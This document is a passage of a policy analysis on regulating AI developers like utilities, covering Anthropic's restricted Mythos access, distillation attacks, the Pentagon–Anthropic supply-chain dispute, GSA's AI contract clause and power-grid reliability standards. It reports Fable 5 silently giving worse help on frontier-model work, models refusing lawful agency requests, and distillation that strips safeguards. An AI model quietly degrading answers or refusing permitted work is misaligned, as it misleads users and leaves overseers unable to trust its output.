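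By November 2026, two products could differ mainly in who their customers were. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, whose safeguards block or limit its help in risky areas, while Mythos is only for vetted security teams and life scientists.

The draft law lists "version availability" among the practices it covers, so a company that Anthropic had excluded from Mythos could claim discrimination. The outcome might depend on how Anthropic had chosen the companies that got access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that by June more than 200 companies and governments had it. Anthropic would have difficulty showing that a list drawn up this way treated similar applicants alike.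 In October it opened a three-tier access program open to applications from any security team. This program would be much easier to defend, as long as Anthropic applied the same criteria to everyone.

A strict equality rule with no working security exception could have made the situation in April worse. Anthropic could have treated everybody equally by releasing Mythos Preview to the public, including criminals, or by giving it to nobody, which would have denied defenders their head start. A third option was to release it with safeguards that blocked only attacks, but Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards.

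However, vetting also lets a developer favor its own products. In August 2026, Anthropic's enterprise customers gained access to Mythos 5 through Claude Security, the company's own tool for finding software flaws. Makers of rival tools had to work with Anthropic as partners or register their interest. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives a sensible safety reason: Claude Security's users receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, and cannot ask the model to write an attack. But a rival's tool could be just as restricted. A neutrality rule could require Anthropic to publish its security requirements and admit any tool that met them, without forcing the company to give anyone unrestricted access.

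The government's part in these decisions complicates the exception for legal compliance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone on June 12, 2026, after the Commerce Department used export controls to bar it from giving foreigners access. The exception would clearly cover obeying such an order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, but *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes this as a response to a request.

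A request isn't a law or a court order, so an excluded customer might have been able to sue OpenAI under the draft. In July, CNBC's sources said the administration was dictating which companies got access, while the White House called participation "voluntary" (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). If participation was voluntary, a developer could not claim that the law had left it no choice.

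### Customers under suspicion

Suppose a developer's monitoring turns up inconclusive evidence that a business customer is using its model to write fraudulent emails. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, OpenAI can suspend a customer when the law requires it, when the customer has broken the rules or when suspension is necessary to prevent harm. The draft law would require OpenAI to publish these policies, which it already does, and apply them evenly.

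The *Brophy* court thought suspicion was not enough to cut off a telephone customer. The draft is more flexible, because it bans only unreasonable discrimination, but it sets no standard of proof and gives the customer no hearing. The developer's best defense would be to show that it had banned other customers on similar evidence. If its monitoring had flagged two competing companies equally often, it would struggle to explain why it had banned only the one it hadn't invested in.

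A developer can also suspect people it doesn't deal with directly. Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has reviewed services that resell direct access to its models, and those services must look into suspected violations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). The draft law can also cover a reseller, because it "offers" foundation models. The reseller might then have to treat its own customers alike while OpenAI was pressing it to remove some of them.

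### Training a rival on a model's answers

Distillation means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges.

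That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. A developer therefore has to look for patterns across many accounts, and it may sometimes ban an innocent customer whose use fits the pattern. Anthropic presents distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data that distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent.

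The draft law would probably not protect the three Chinese companies, because it has an exception for foreign adversaries. An American competitor that opened an account in its own name, paid the full price and wanted to train on the answers would be a harder case. Anthropic's terms forbid all customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Although this ban wouldn't affect a customer like a bakery, it might deprive a new AI company of its cheapest way to catch up. The draft does not cover what customers may do with a model's outputs, so a court would have to decide whether the ban was indirect discrimination.

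The blogger vrypan argues that it should be illegal for AI developers to restrict lawful uses of the answers their customers have paid for. vrypan compares them to telephone companies, which may charge for calls but may not stop customers from using their lines to build a competing service. The blogger accepts that prices would probably rise in the short term, because developers could no longer afford to sell answers below cost.

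The comparison with telephones is weak here because customers can't copy a telephone network by making calls, while training another model on enough of a model's answers can reproduce a good part of its abilities. A developer required to allow this would have less reason to pay for expensive training, and its refusal policy would stop mattering once a rival had a similar model that didn't refuse. Still, the safety argument also protects Anthropic's sales, so a regulator should want evidence that a particular distilled model is dangerous.

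Anthropic briefly went further in June 2026, when it disclosed in the technical report for Fable 5 that the model would quietly give less effective help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Users would see when the cybersecurity and biology safeguards had intervened, but not when these limits had. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to protect its maker's goals, and later added that Anthropic had retreated after widespread outrage from researchers.

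This episode is the best argument for the draft's transparency clause. A customer who doesn't know that the answers it gets are worse can't complain about discrimination, and may ship faulty software. Anthropic disclosed the policy, but in a 319-page document, and the draft would require it to put such policies somewhere "easily accessible."

### The arguments over neutrality

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) make the broader case for a neutrality rule in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted its 2015 net neutrality rules, which were forerunners of the broadband rules that the Sixth Circuit threw out. Nine in ten companies in a recent class at Y Combinator, a program for start-ups, were built around AI, and nearly all of them depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These three also sell their own applications, so they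 compete with companies that cannot operate without them. Ramzanali and Wheeler regard the Windsurf cut-off as a supplier using a "kill switch" on a competitor.

They also worry about Cursor, another coding tool. In January 2026, Anthropic moved to stop the developer xAI, a Cursor customer, from using Claude through Cursor. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has since bought Cursor, so Cursor now belongs to a competitor of Anthropic, roughly as Windsurf would have if OpenAI had bought it. A neutrality rule would stop Anthropic from cutting Cursor off for being owned by a competitor. It would do less about Cursor steering its users toward xAI's models, because the draft regulates how developers treat customers, not which models an application recommends.

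A developer can reply that it doesn't have enough computers to serve everyone and can't add chips quickly, even for customers willing to pay. Palazzolo, in *Anthropic's Compute Crunch Strikes Again*, reported on a shortage at Anthropic in 2026, when the company's annualized revenue had grown 58% since the end of February. But a shortage doesn't explain why Windsurf in particular should get less service. If capacity were a fifth too small, a developer could cut every customer's allowance by a fifth. It might have good reasons to spare hospitals, which the draft's general clause would probably allow. But the flat ban on favoring affiliates is too rigid, because it would apply even if the hospital's supplier were one of the developer's partners.

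The security objection is strongest against the draft as written, which could push developers toward blanket refusals, as a strict duty to carry could. A corrected exception would address much but not all of this objection, because someone would still have to judge whether a developer's fears were reasonable.

American law also lets most businesses choose their customers. Kaplan's position is ordinary by that standard, since few companies want to supply their main competitor. Windsurf had alternatives because no developer had even half of the business market, and it survived by using other models and suppliers. But some frustrated users left for competitors in the meantime, and a smaller company built around a single model might have failed.

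A required notice period would have helped Windsurf without settling whether Anthropic had to keep it as a customer. Cognition's statement blamed the shortage on the short notice, since other suppliers could not provide enough capacity so quickly. Congress could require 90 days' notice when a developer drops a paying customer for commercial reasons, and still allow immediate cut-offs for fraud or security threats. A 90-day period starting on June 3, 2025, would have ended in September, well over a month after OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf fell through.

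## The US government as a customer: the Pentagon dispute and the federal contract clause

The Pentagon had much more power as a customer than Windsurf, which could do little except complain when Anthropic stopped selling to it. In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for every lawful purpose, much as a telephone customer can use a line, and insisted on two exceptions. The Pentagon responded by excluding Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work on them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, then proposed a contract clause that would have stopped AI models from refusing government requests on the basis of a company's own policies.

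Both demands resemble a duty to serve, but they are a buyer's conditions, so a company that dislikes them can, in theory, sell to someone else.

### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, under a usage policy looser than Anthropic's public one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but not mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare," in which weapons attack without a human decision.

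These two prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy. A monitor on Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but it could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Claude's refusals came from its training, not the contract, so giving up both prohibitions would not have changed what the installed model answered or refused.

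The model's own refusals had already caused trouble elsewhere in the government. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model suitable for the CDC's work. The court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the solution.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a military platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put similar language in all its contracts for AI services.

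Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each exception. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. A utility could make a similar objection, since an electricity company does not have to connect a building with dangerous wiring. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI made new things possible that existing law did not address. A common carrier would have trouble making this argument, because under the *Brophy* decision a telephone company could refuse uses that the law prohibited, but not lawful uses that it thought the law should prohibit.

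The Pentagon said Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael recalled a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either prohibition. If his account is right, an officer might have had to phone Anthropic during an attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a larger role in military decisions than this, but even having to ask a company for exceptions would worry a military customer.

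### The ultimatum and the ban

On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's term. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. The two threats conflicted, because using the Act would have meant treating Claude as essential to the military rather than as a risk to it.

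The second threat came closest to a duty to serve, because Anthropic could not have escaped it by giving up the contract. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has decided whether the Act allows the government to demand a model on those terms.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic," and on March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. He used two different laws to do this, so the dispute went to two courts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

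Government lawyers later described the effects more narrowly than Hegseth had. They told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

Anthropic could not leave without risk, either. Trump gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful during that time. Amodei had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying, "I think we are very close here."

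### The California ruling

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first law, known as section 3252. Congress passed the law because it worried about attacks on military computer systems through their supply chains. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that Anthropic did not meet this definition. She also found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond before the ban.

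Lin wrote in her ruling that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. She objected to the much wider measures, including Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

Much of the case depended on whether Anthropic could change Claude after delivery. Michael had warned that the company might disable the model or alter its behavior during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. To change it, Anthropic would have to train a new model and supply it as a replacement, rather than send an update as with ordinary software. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new model before approving it for use. Government lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

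### The D.C. Circuit and the next version of Claude

The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) reached the opposite result on September 25, upholding the designation by two votes to one under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions," but held that the law covers such conduct whatever the motive.

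The two courts could disagree because the laws use different words. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252.

Anthropic also told the D.C. Circuit that it had no remote "kill switch." The majority replied that the Pentagon could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber." The Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic would shape each one's behavior through training. The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

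This fear is exaggerated if it means that Anthropic might switch off a model the Pentagon has already installed, but more reasonable if it is about replacement models. The Pentagon can test a new version, but tests miss rare refusals. Suppose a new version wrongly refuses one military request in 10,000. A test of 3,000 typical requests would miss the problem about three times in four. The Pentagon could keep the old version, but it would fall behind as other countries' models improved.

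However, the same worry applies to every developer that trains its models to refuse some requests, including OpenAI. A company could sign the Pentagon's term allowing all lawful uses and still deliver a model whose training leads it to refuse a lawful order. If training a model to refuse requests counts as manipulating it to deny its function, the Pentagon could presumably exclude that company too. No court has considered such a case.

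The majority also excused the Pentagon from looking for a milder solution, saying that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude. But Anthropic's two prohibitions, one of which covered autonomous weapons, had nothing to do with most of those uses, such as writing payroll software for the Pentagon.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage," she concluded that Congress meant it to cover only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

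Henderson's reading seems better suited to the problem. A saboteur hides what a product will do, so the Pentagon cannot plan around it. Anthropic stated its two prohibitions in the contract, so the Pentagon could plan around them or buy a different model. Still, the majority could answer that an honest company's trained refusals can also surprise people, including the company.

The majority and Lin also disagreed about Anthropic's free-speech claim. The majority relied on the order of events, in reasoning that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon had hired it and tried to expand the relationship, and acted only after Anthropic rejected the contract term. This explains well why the dispute began when it did, but it explains less convincingly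 why the government's response was so broad. Lin, however, was reviewing broader measures than the D.C. Circuit was.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* listed Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, among the supporters of the request. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to different threats. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The full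 court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

### How far the Pentagon's demand resembled a duty to serve

"All lawful uses" is close to the standard that *Brophy* set for telephone companies. If every customer had a right to all lawful uses, Anthropic could no longer have a usage policy stricter than the law.

But the Pentagon wanted this right only for itself and its contractors. Anthropic's public usage policy was already stricter than the one the Pentagon rejected, so the Pentagon was asking for better terms than other customers had, and a nondiscrimination rule would not have helped it much. A regulator might well have decided that the military and an ordinary business are not similarly situated, but that would have allowed Anthropic to treat them differently without requiring it to.

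The Pentagon also had other suppliers, which weakens the usual case for a duty to serve. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

When a utility and a customer disagree about a refusal, a regulator or a court normally decides who is right. Here the customer was the Pentagon, and Hegseth, who headed it, decided that the refusal was unacceptable and chose the penalty. Courts reviewed his decision only afterwards. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

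The penalty was the opposite of what utility law would impose. When a regulator finds that a utility has wrongly refused service, it orders the utility to provide it. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for withholding some services by barring it, after a transition, from providing any. A company that loses a customer over terms of use ordinarily loses only that customer's business, which here was a contract worth up to $200 million, but Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

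In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology." Thayer, who is with the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. The uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier and to write clear terms into its contracts, but a much weaker reason to interfere with Anthropic's sales to other customers.

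### The federal contract clause in three versions

GSA took a gentler approach and wrote its terms into a standard contract clause, 552.239-7001. It released a first draft on March 6, 2026, a week after Trump's order against Anthropic, and a revised draft on June 17, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

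GSA issued the final text in late September as a class deviation, a purchasing policy that can take effect before formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers could use it immediately and could also add it to existing contracts. The policy applies when the government buys an AI model or a product built around one, but generally not when a contractor uses AI only for its own internal work.

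The table compares the three versions. A dash marks the points on which Will's article does not describe the June wording.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | No refusals based on a company's discretionary policies, but no duty to retrain the model | Narrower license for the government | Clause overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service |
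| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to keep the model truthful, neutral and nonpartisan | Kept the "unbiased AI principles" | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective on factual questions |
| Testing | Government may run its own tests at any time and keep them secret | — | Government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and unsolicited ideological content |
| Suspension | Until the company fixes performance problems | Until the company fixes performance problems | At any time |
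| Notice of change | Within seven days of identifying a change that increases bias or weakens guardrails, among other effects | — | Within seven days, for material changes that increase bias, weaken guardrails or degrade performance |

### A ban on refusals that left training alone

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose." Under the license, the system could not refuse to produce an answer or analysis because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or developer. The draft specified that this did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its parameters.

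That sentence would have required a developer to remove filters, system instructions and contract terms that blocked lawful government work. But it would have let the model keep every refusal it had learned in training, even those based on the same discretionary policy. This was a large gap, because a developer could have kept a rule by training the model to follow it instead of enforcing it with a filter.

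This would probably have made refusals cruder. A developer can switch a biology filter off for the CDC and leave it on for everyone else. Giving each customer different trained refusals is harder, because it can require a separate version of the model. Anthropic already had such a version, Claude Gov, but a smaller developer might have only one model to sell.

People would also have argued over the word "discretionary". A refusal that the law requires is clearly not discretionary. But if no law forbids a developer to explain how to make a virus more contagious, its model's refusal to explain this to anyone is a discretionary policy, however sensible, and the draft had no exception for dangerous subjects. The draft also defined the government as anyone entitled to buy through GSA, which for technology can include state and local agencies, so a county office might have gained the same right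 to an answer as a federal virus laboratory.

Some agencies might have agreed to softer terms. The draft let an agency and a contractor jointly revise the paragraph on refusals when the agency placed an order. An agency that only wanted help with its correspondence would have had little reason to insist on answers about viruses. The list of terms they could revise did not include the paragraph on neutrality.

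GSA softened the clause after contractors objected to the March draft. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower license in the June version. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes another concession, which requires the government to give written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause.

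Will's article on the final clause does not mention a ban on refusals. GSA may have dropped the ban along with the broad license, although the omission is weak evidence. The final clause overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, but this matters only where a company's policy would take away a right the clause gives the government. If the clause no longer promises the government an answer to every lawful request, a policy of refusing some requests does not conflict with it.

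The government can still bargain for fewer refusals in an individual contract. As a buyer, it avoids much of the First Amendment problem that a law entitling every customer to fewer refusals would face. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that this bargaining may sometimes be contentious.

### Neutrality and the government's own tests

The March draft required a model to be "a neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favor "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion." It did not name a dogma from the political right. A developer would reasonably have expected the government to look harder for left-leaning bias than for right-leaning bias.

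The final clause mostly drops this language. It instead requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively and to acknowledge uncertainty. Few developers would object to that goal, since they already want accurate models. But the clause now covers training, which the March ban on refusals deliberately excluded. If a developer sells the same model to everyone, any training changes it makes to satisfy the government will also affect the answers ordinary users get.

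The tests still have a political element, because the government can check a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Under the March draft, it did not have to show the company its questions or methods. There is a good reason for secrecy, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass the test without improving its other answers. But a company that fails a secret test cannot easily show that the test was unfair, whereas a telephone company can challenge the evidence against it in a rate hearing.

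The government's power to stop using a model also grew. The first two versions allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed," and the final version allows it "at any time." Customers can usually stop using a product whenever they like, so this is much less unusual than the supply chain designation. The power could still affect how models behave, because a developer that fears suspension may train its model to avoid political subjects. Refusing to compare two tax plans, for example, would keep a model from favoring one but make it less useful to a Treasury economist.

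If the government ends an order because a contractor broke the rules, the final clause caps the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the AI system at 25% of the order's value. On a $4 million order, the contractor would owe at most $1 million for removal.

GSA also had to decide which companies the clause should bind, because a contractor often sells a product built on another company's model. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the June draft passed duties down the whole supply chain, including to developers that had no contract with the government. PSC called this unworkable for the developers of open-weight models. A contractor can download such a model without contacting its developer, and the developer has no reason to sign anything. The final clause passes the duties only to subcontractors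 that handle government data, so a developer that publishes a model and never sees the data should be exempt.

### Would a stricter refusal rule require notice?

The final clause requires a contractor to tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change to a model that materially increases bias in its output, "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints," or degrades the performance or truthfulness of its answers. In the March draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change, and the notice had to explain the change's purpose and any drawbacks.

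This duty is lighter than a tariff's, which requires notice before a change. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw on Monday can release a safety update the same day and tell the government by the following Monday. An agency might then rely for several days on a model that has become worse at its work. The March draft partly addressed this by asking contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer both the old and new versions for 15 or 30 days, depending on the size of the change, before replacing the old one.

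A developer that loosened a model, such as by removing a filter on questions about explosives, would clearly have to give notice. A change to a behavioral specification would not require notice by itself, because the duty concerns what the model does. When OpenAI let users override its principle on side effects, for example, an agency with this clause in its contract would have been entitled to notice only if its model then behaved materially differently.

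A stricter refusal rule increases guardrails and constraints, so the part of the clause about them does not apply. The developer would have to give notice only if the rule degraded the model's performance or made its output more biased.

Whether a refusal counts as bad performance depends on how the government measures performance. Suppose scientists at a health agency ask a model 1,000 questions a day, and a new biology filter raises refusals from 10 to 60. The other 940 answers are as good as before. Performance is unchanged if it means the quality of the answers, but it has fallen from 99% to 94% if it means how often the model does what the scientists ask. The second measure makes more sense for an agency that bought the model to get work done, and the CDC would probably have agreed in 2025. But the clause does not clearly require that measure, and a developer could argue in good faith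 that declining a dangerous request is good performance.

The same filter might have no effect on an agency that processes tax returns. The developer would have to decide whether "materially" applies to its government customers as a group or to each one. An average across all of them could hide the effect on the health agency, because most government work has nothing to do with viruses.

Silent restrictions, such as Fable 5's limits on help with developing frontier models, are easier to classify. If a government laboratory had used Fable 5 for that work under the final clause, Anthropic would almost certainly have had to report the change. The answers would have been worse, and the laboratory might not have noticed.

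Bias could also trigger the duty to report. Even a rule that seems neutral, such as one against writing campaign material, would increase bias in the model's output if it mostly blocked requests on behalf of one party. The developer would have to compare refusals across parties to know whether it had anything to report.

Developers can measure a change in refusals. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, a developer would need to test about 2,300 requests on each version of the model, which software can do quickly. Choosing requests that resemble the agency's real work is harder. The March draft severely restricted human review of government data, and Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts at all. A developer might learn about a problem only from the agency's complaint, too late to give useful notice.

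The clause therefore covers looser models better than stricter ones, although the government's recent complaints have been about strictness. Katsas worried that overly constrained models might fail during operations, and the CDC's problem was also too many refusals. GSA could fix this by requiring notice of any change that materially increases how often a model declines an agency's lawful requests. The developer could still make the change immediately, and the agency would know to look for another model or ask for an exception.

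Only the government receives these notices. A private hospital that uses the same model gets no warning when the model becomes stricter, even though its doctors may need the same answers as the CDC. Publishing notices of new restrictions would help such customers and do little harm. Publishing notices of weakened guardrails would be riskier, because criminals would also learn when a model had become easier to misuse.

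## Power-grid reliability standards applied to model behavior

The federal contract clause does not make clear whether a stricter filter counts as worse performance. Electricity regulators have more experience defining poor performance. Since 2007, the companies that run the main American power grid have had to follow detailed reliability standards or risk fines. These standards are mainly critical-infrastructure regulation.

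### How a blackout made voluntary rules mandatory

On August 14, 2003, high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down. The local company's alarm software had failed, so its operators didn't realize how serious the situation was. The failures spread until more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada had lost power. The economic losses came to about $10 billion, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025).

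The electricity industry already had rules that might have prevented the 2003 blackout. After a large blackout in 1965, electricity companies formed a council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which relied on peer pressure to enforce its rules. Investigators found that companies had broken those rules and that the violations contributed directly to the 2003 blackout. *After the Blackout* (2015) recounts that a joint US-Canadian task force recommended making the rules mandatory.

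A NERC panel had asked for mandatory standards in 1997, and by February 1999 NERC's board had approved the text of a proposed law. Congress considered several bills containing the text but passed none. After the blackout, it adopted the text almost word for word in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

Under the law, NERC writes the standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves or rejects them. FERC's *Reliability Explainer* describes the procedure. A team of experts drafts a standard in open meetings. Ten groups, including generators, transmission operators and large industrial customers, then vote on it, and it needs a supermajority to pass. Households can comment but have no vote. Once NERC's board and FERC approve the standard, it binds the companies it covers. Six regional bodies audit those companies, which also report their own violations. The first mandatory standards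 took effect on June 18, 2007, according to NERC's *Milestones*. In January 2025 FERC set the maximum fine at $1,584,648 per violation per day, though usually only egregious violations bring the highest penalties.

Letting the industry write the standards makes use of its engineers' knowledge, but it can be slow. FERC complained in 2023 that the industry had known since at least 2011 that power plants needed protection from cold weather. As of 2019, a third of the plant owners and operators in one survey still had no provisions for cold weather. In February 2021, a freeze cut off power to millions of Texans, and more than 200 people died. Two years later, FERC approved a standard requiring freeze protection at existing plants. More recently, a standard for wind and solar plants failed several ballots before its drafters found a version that could pass. NERC's board can now order a standard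 itself, but only "in extraordinary circumstances."

No law creates a body like NERC for AI developers, so what one would mean for them has to be inferred. Developers and their business customers could draft standards for model behavior, and a federal agency could approve them. One advantage is that developers know things about their models that no agency does. But developers would be voting on their own obligations, and people who might be harmed by someone using a model would have no more say than households have at NERC. A twelve-year gap between warning and standard would also be far longer than developers usually keep a model in service.

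### What grid regulators measure

Electricity companies report how often the average customer loses power in a year, and for how long. Suppose a storm cuts off 10,000 of a company's 100,000 customers for three hours, and there are no other outages that year. The company would report an average of 0.1 interruptions and 18 minutes without power per customer. The Canada Energy Regulator's *Reporting of Electric Reliability Information by Canadian Entities* suggests using the frequency and duration of interruptions on transmission lines to judge whether NERC is improving reliability. Figures for household customers would be less useful because they also count failures on local lines, which NERC's standards don't cover.

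Another measure concerns whether a region has enough power plants. Planners commonly aim for demand to exceed supply on no more than one day in ten years, on average. *Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Moura and Hegerle, 2026) used this target to show FERC which regions were at risk of shortages. The target is the best known in the industry, but it is not one of NERC's mandatory standards. The national regulator can't enforce it because decisions about how much generation to build mostly belong to the states.

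The grid also has to survive the loss of any one important component. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, because a system of N parts must still work with N minus one. Operators study what would happen if, say, their largest generator suddenly stopped, and run the system so that the remaining equipment could take over without overloading. The rule doesn't require them to estimate how likely the generator is to fail.

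### Deadlines for patches and configuration changes

The grid's cybersecurity standards mostly tell companies what to do and by when. Under NERC's *CIP-007-6*, a company must check for new security patches for its more important control systems at least once every 35 days. It then has another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk some other way. A patch released the day after a check could therefore go uninstalled for about 70 days, or longer if the company chooses a plan. The company's own senior manager can extend the plan's deadline.

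These periods are maximum delays. A company can install an urgent patch within the hour and doesn't need FERC's permission.

A companion standard, CIP-010, covers changes to a system's configuration, such as its operating system, installed software and open network ports. The company must authorize and document each change, check beforehand which security controls it could affect, and confirm afterwards that those controls still work. It then has 30 days to update its configuration record. For the most important systems, it must also test changes before using them and look for unauthorized changes at least once every 35 days. The company may skip the advance test in emergencies, such as a threat to life or an ongoing cyberattack.

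FERC approved successors to both standards in March 2026. They will become mandatory on July 1, 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), though companies can adopt them early. Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* still advises companies to follow the 35-day schedule.

A post on the trade site Energy Central criticizes the patch rule for ignoring how much risk each patch removes. With a deadline close, a company may have to spend time on a trivial flaw instead of fixing something more serious. A similar rule for AI would encourage developers to issue safety updates on schedule whether or not the updates made their models safer.

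### Whether the mandatory standards worked

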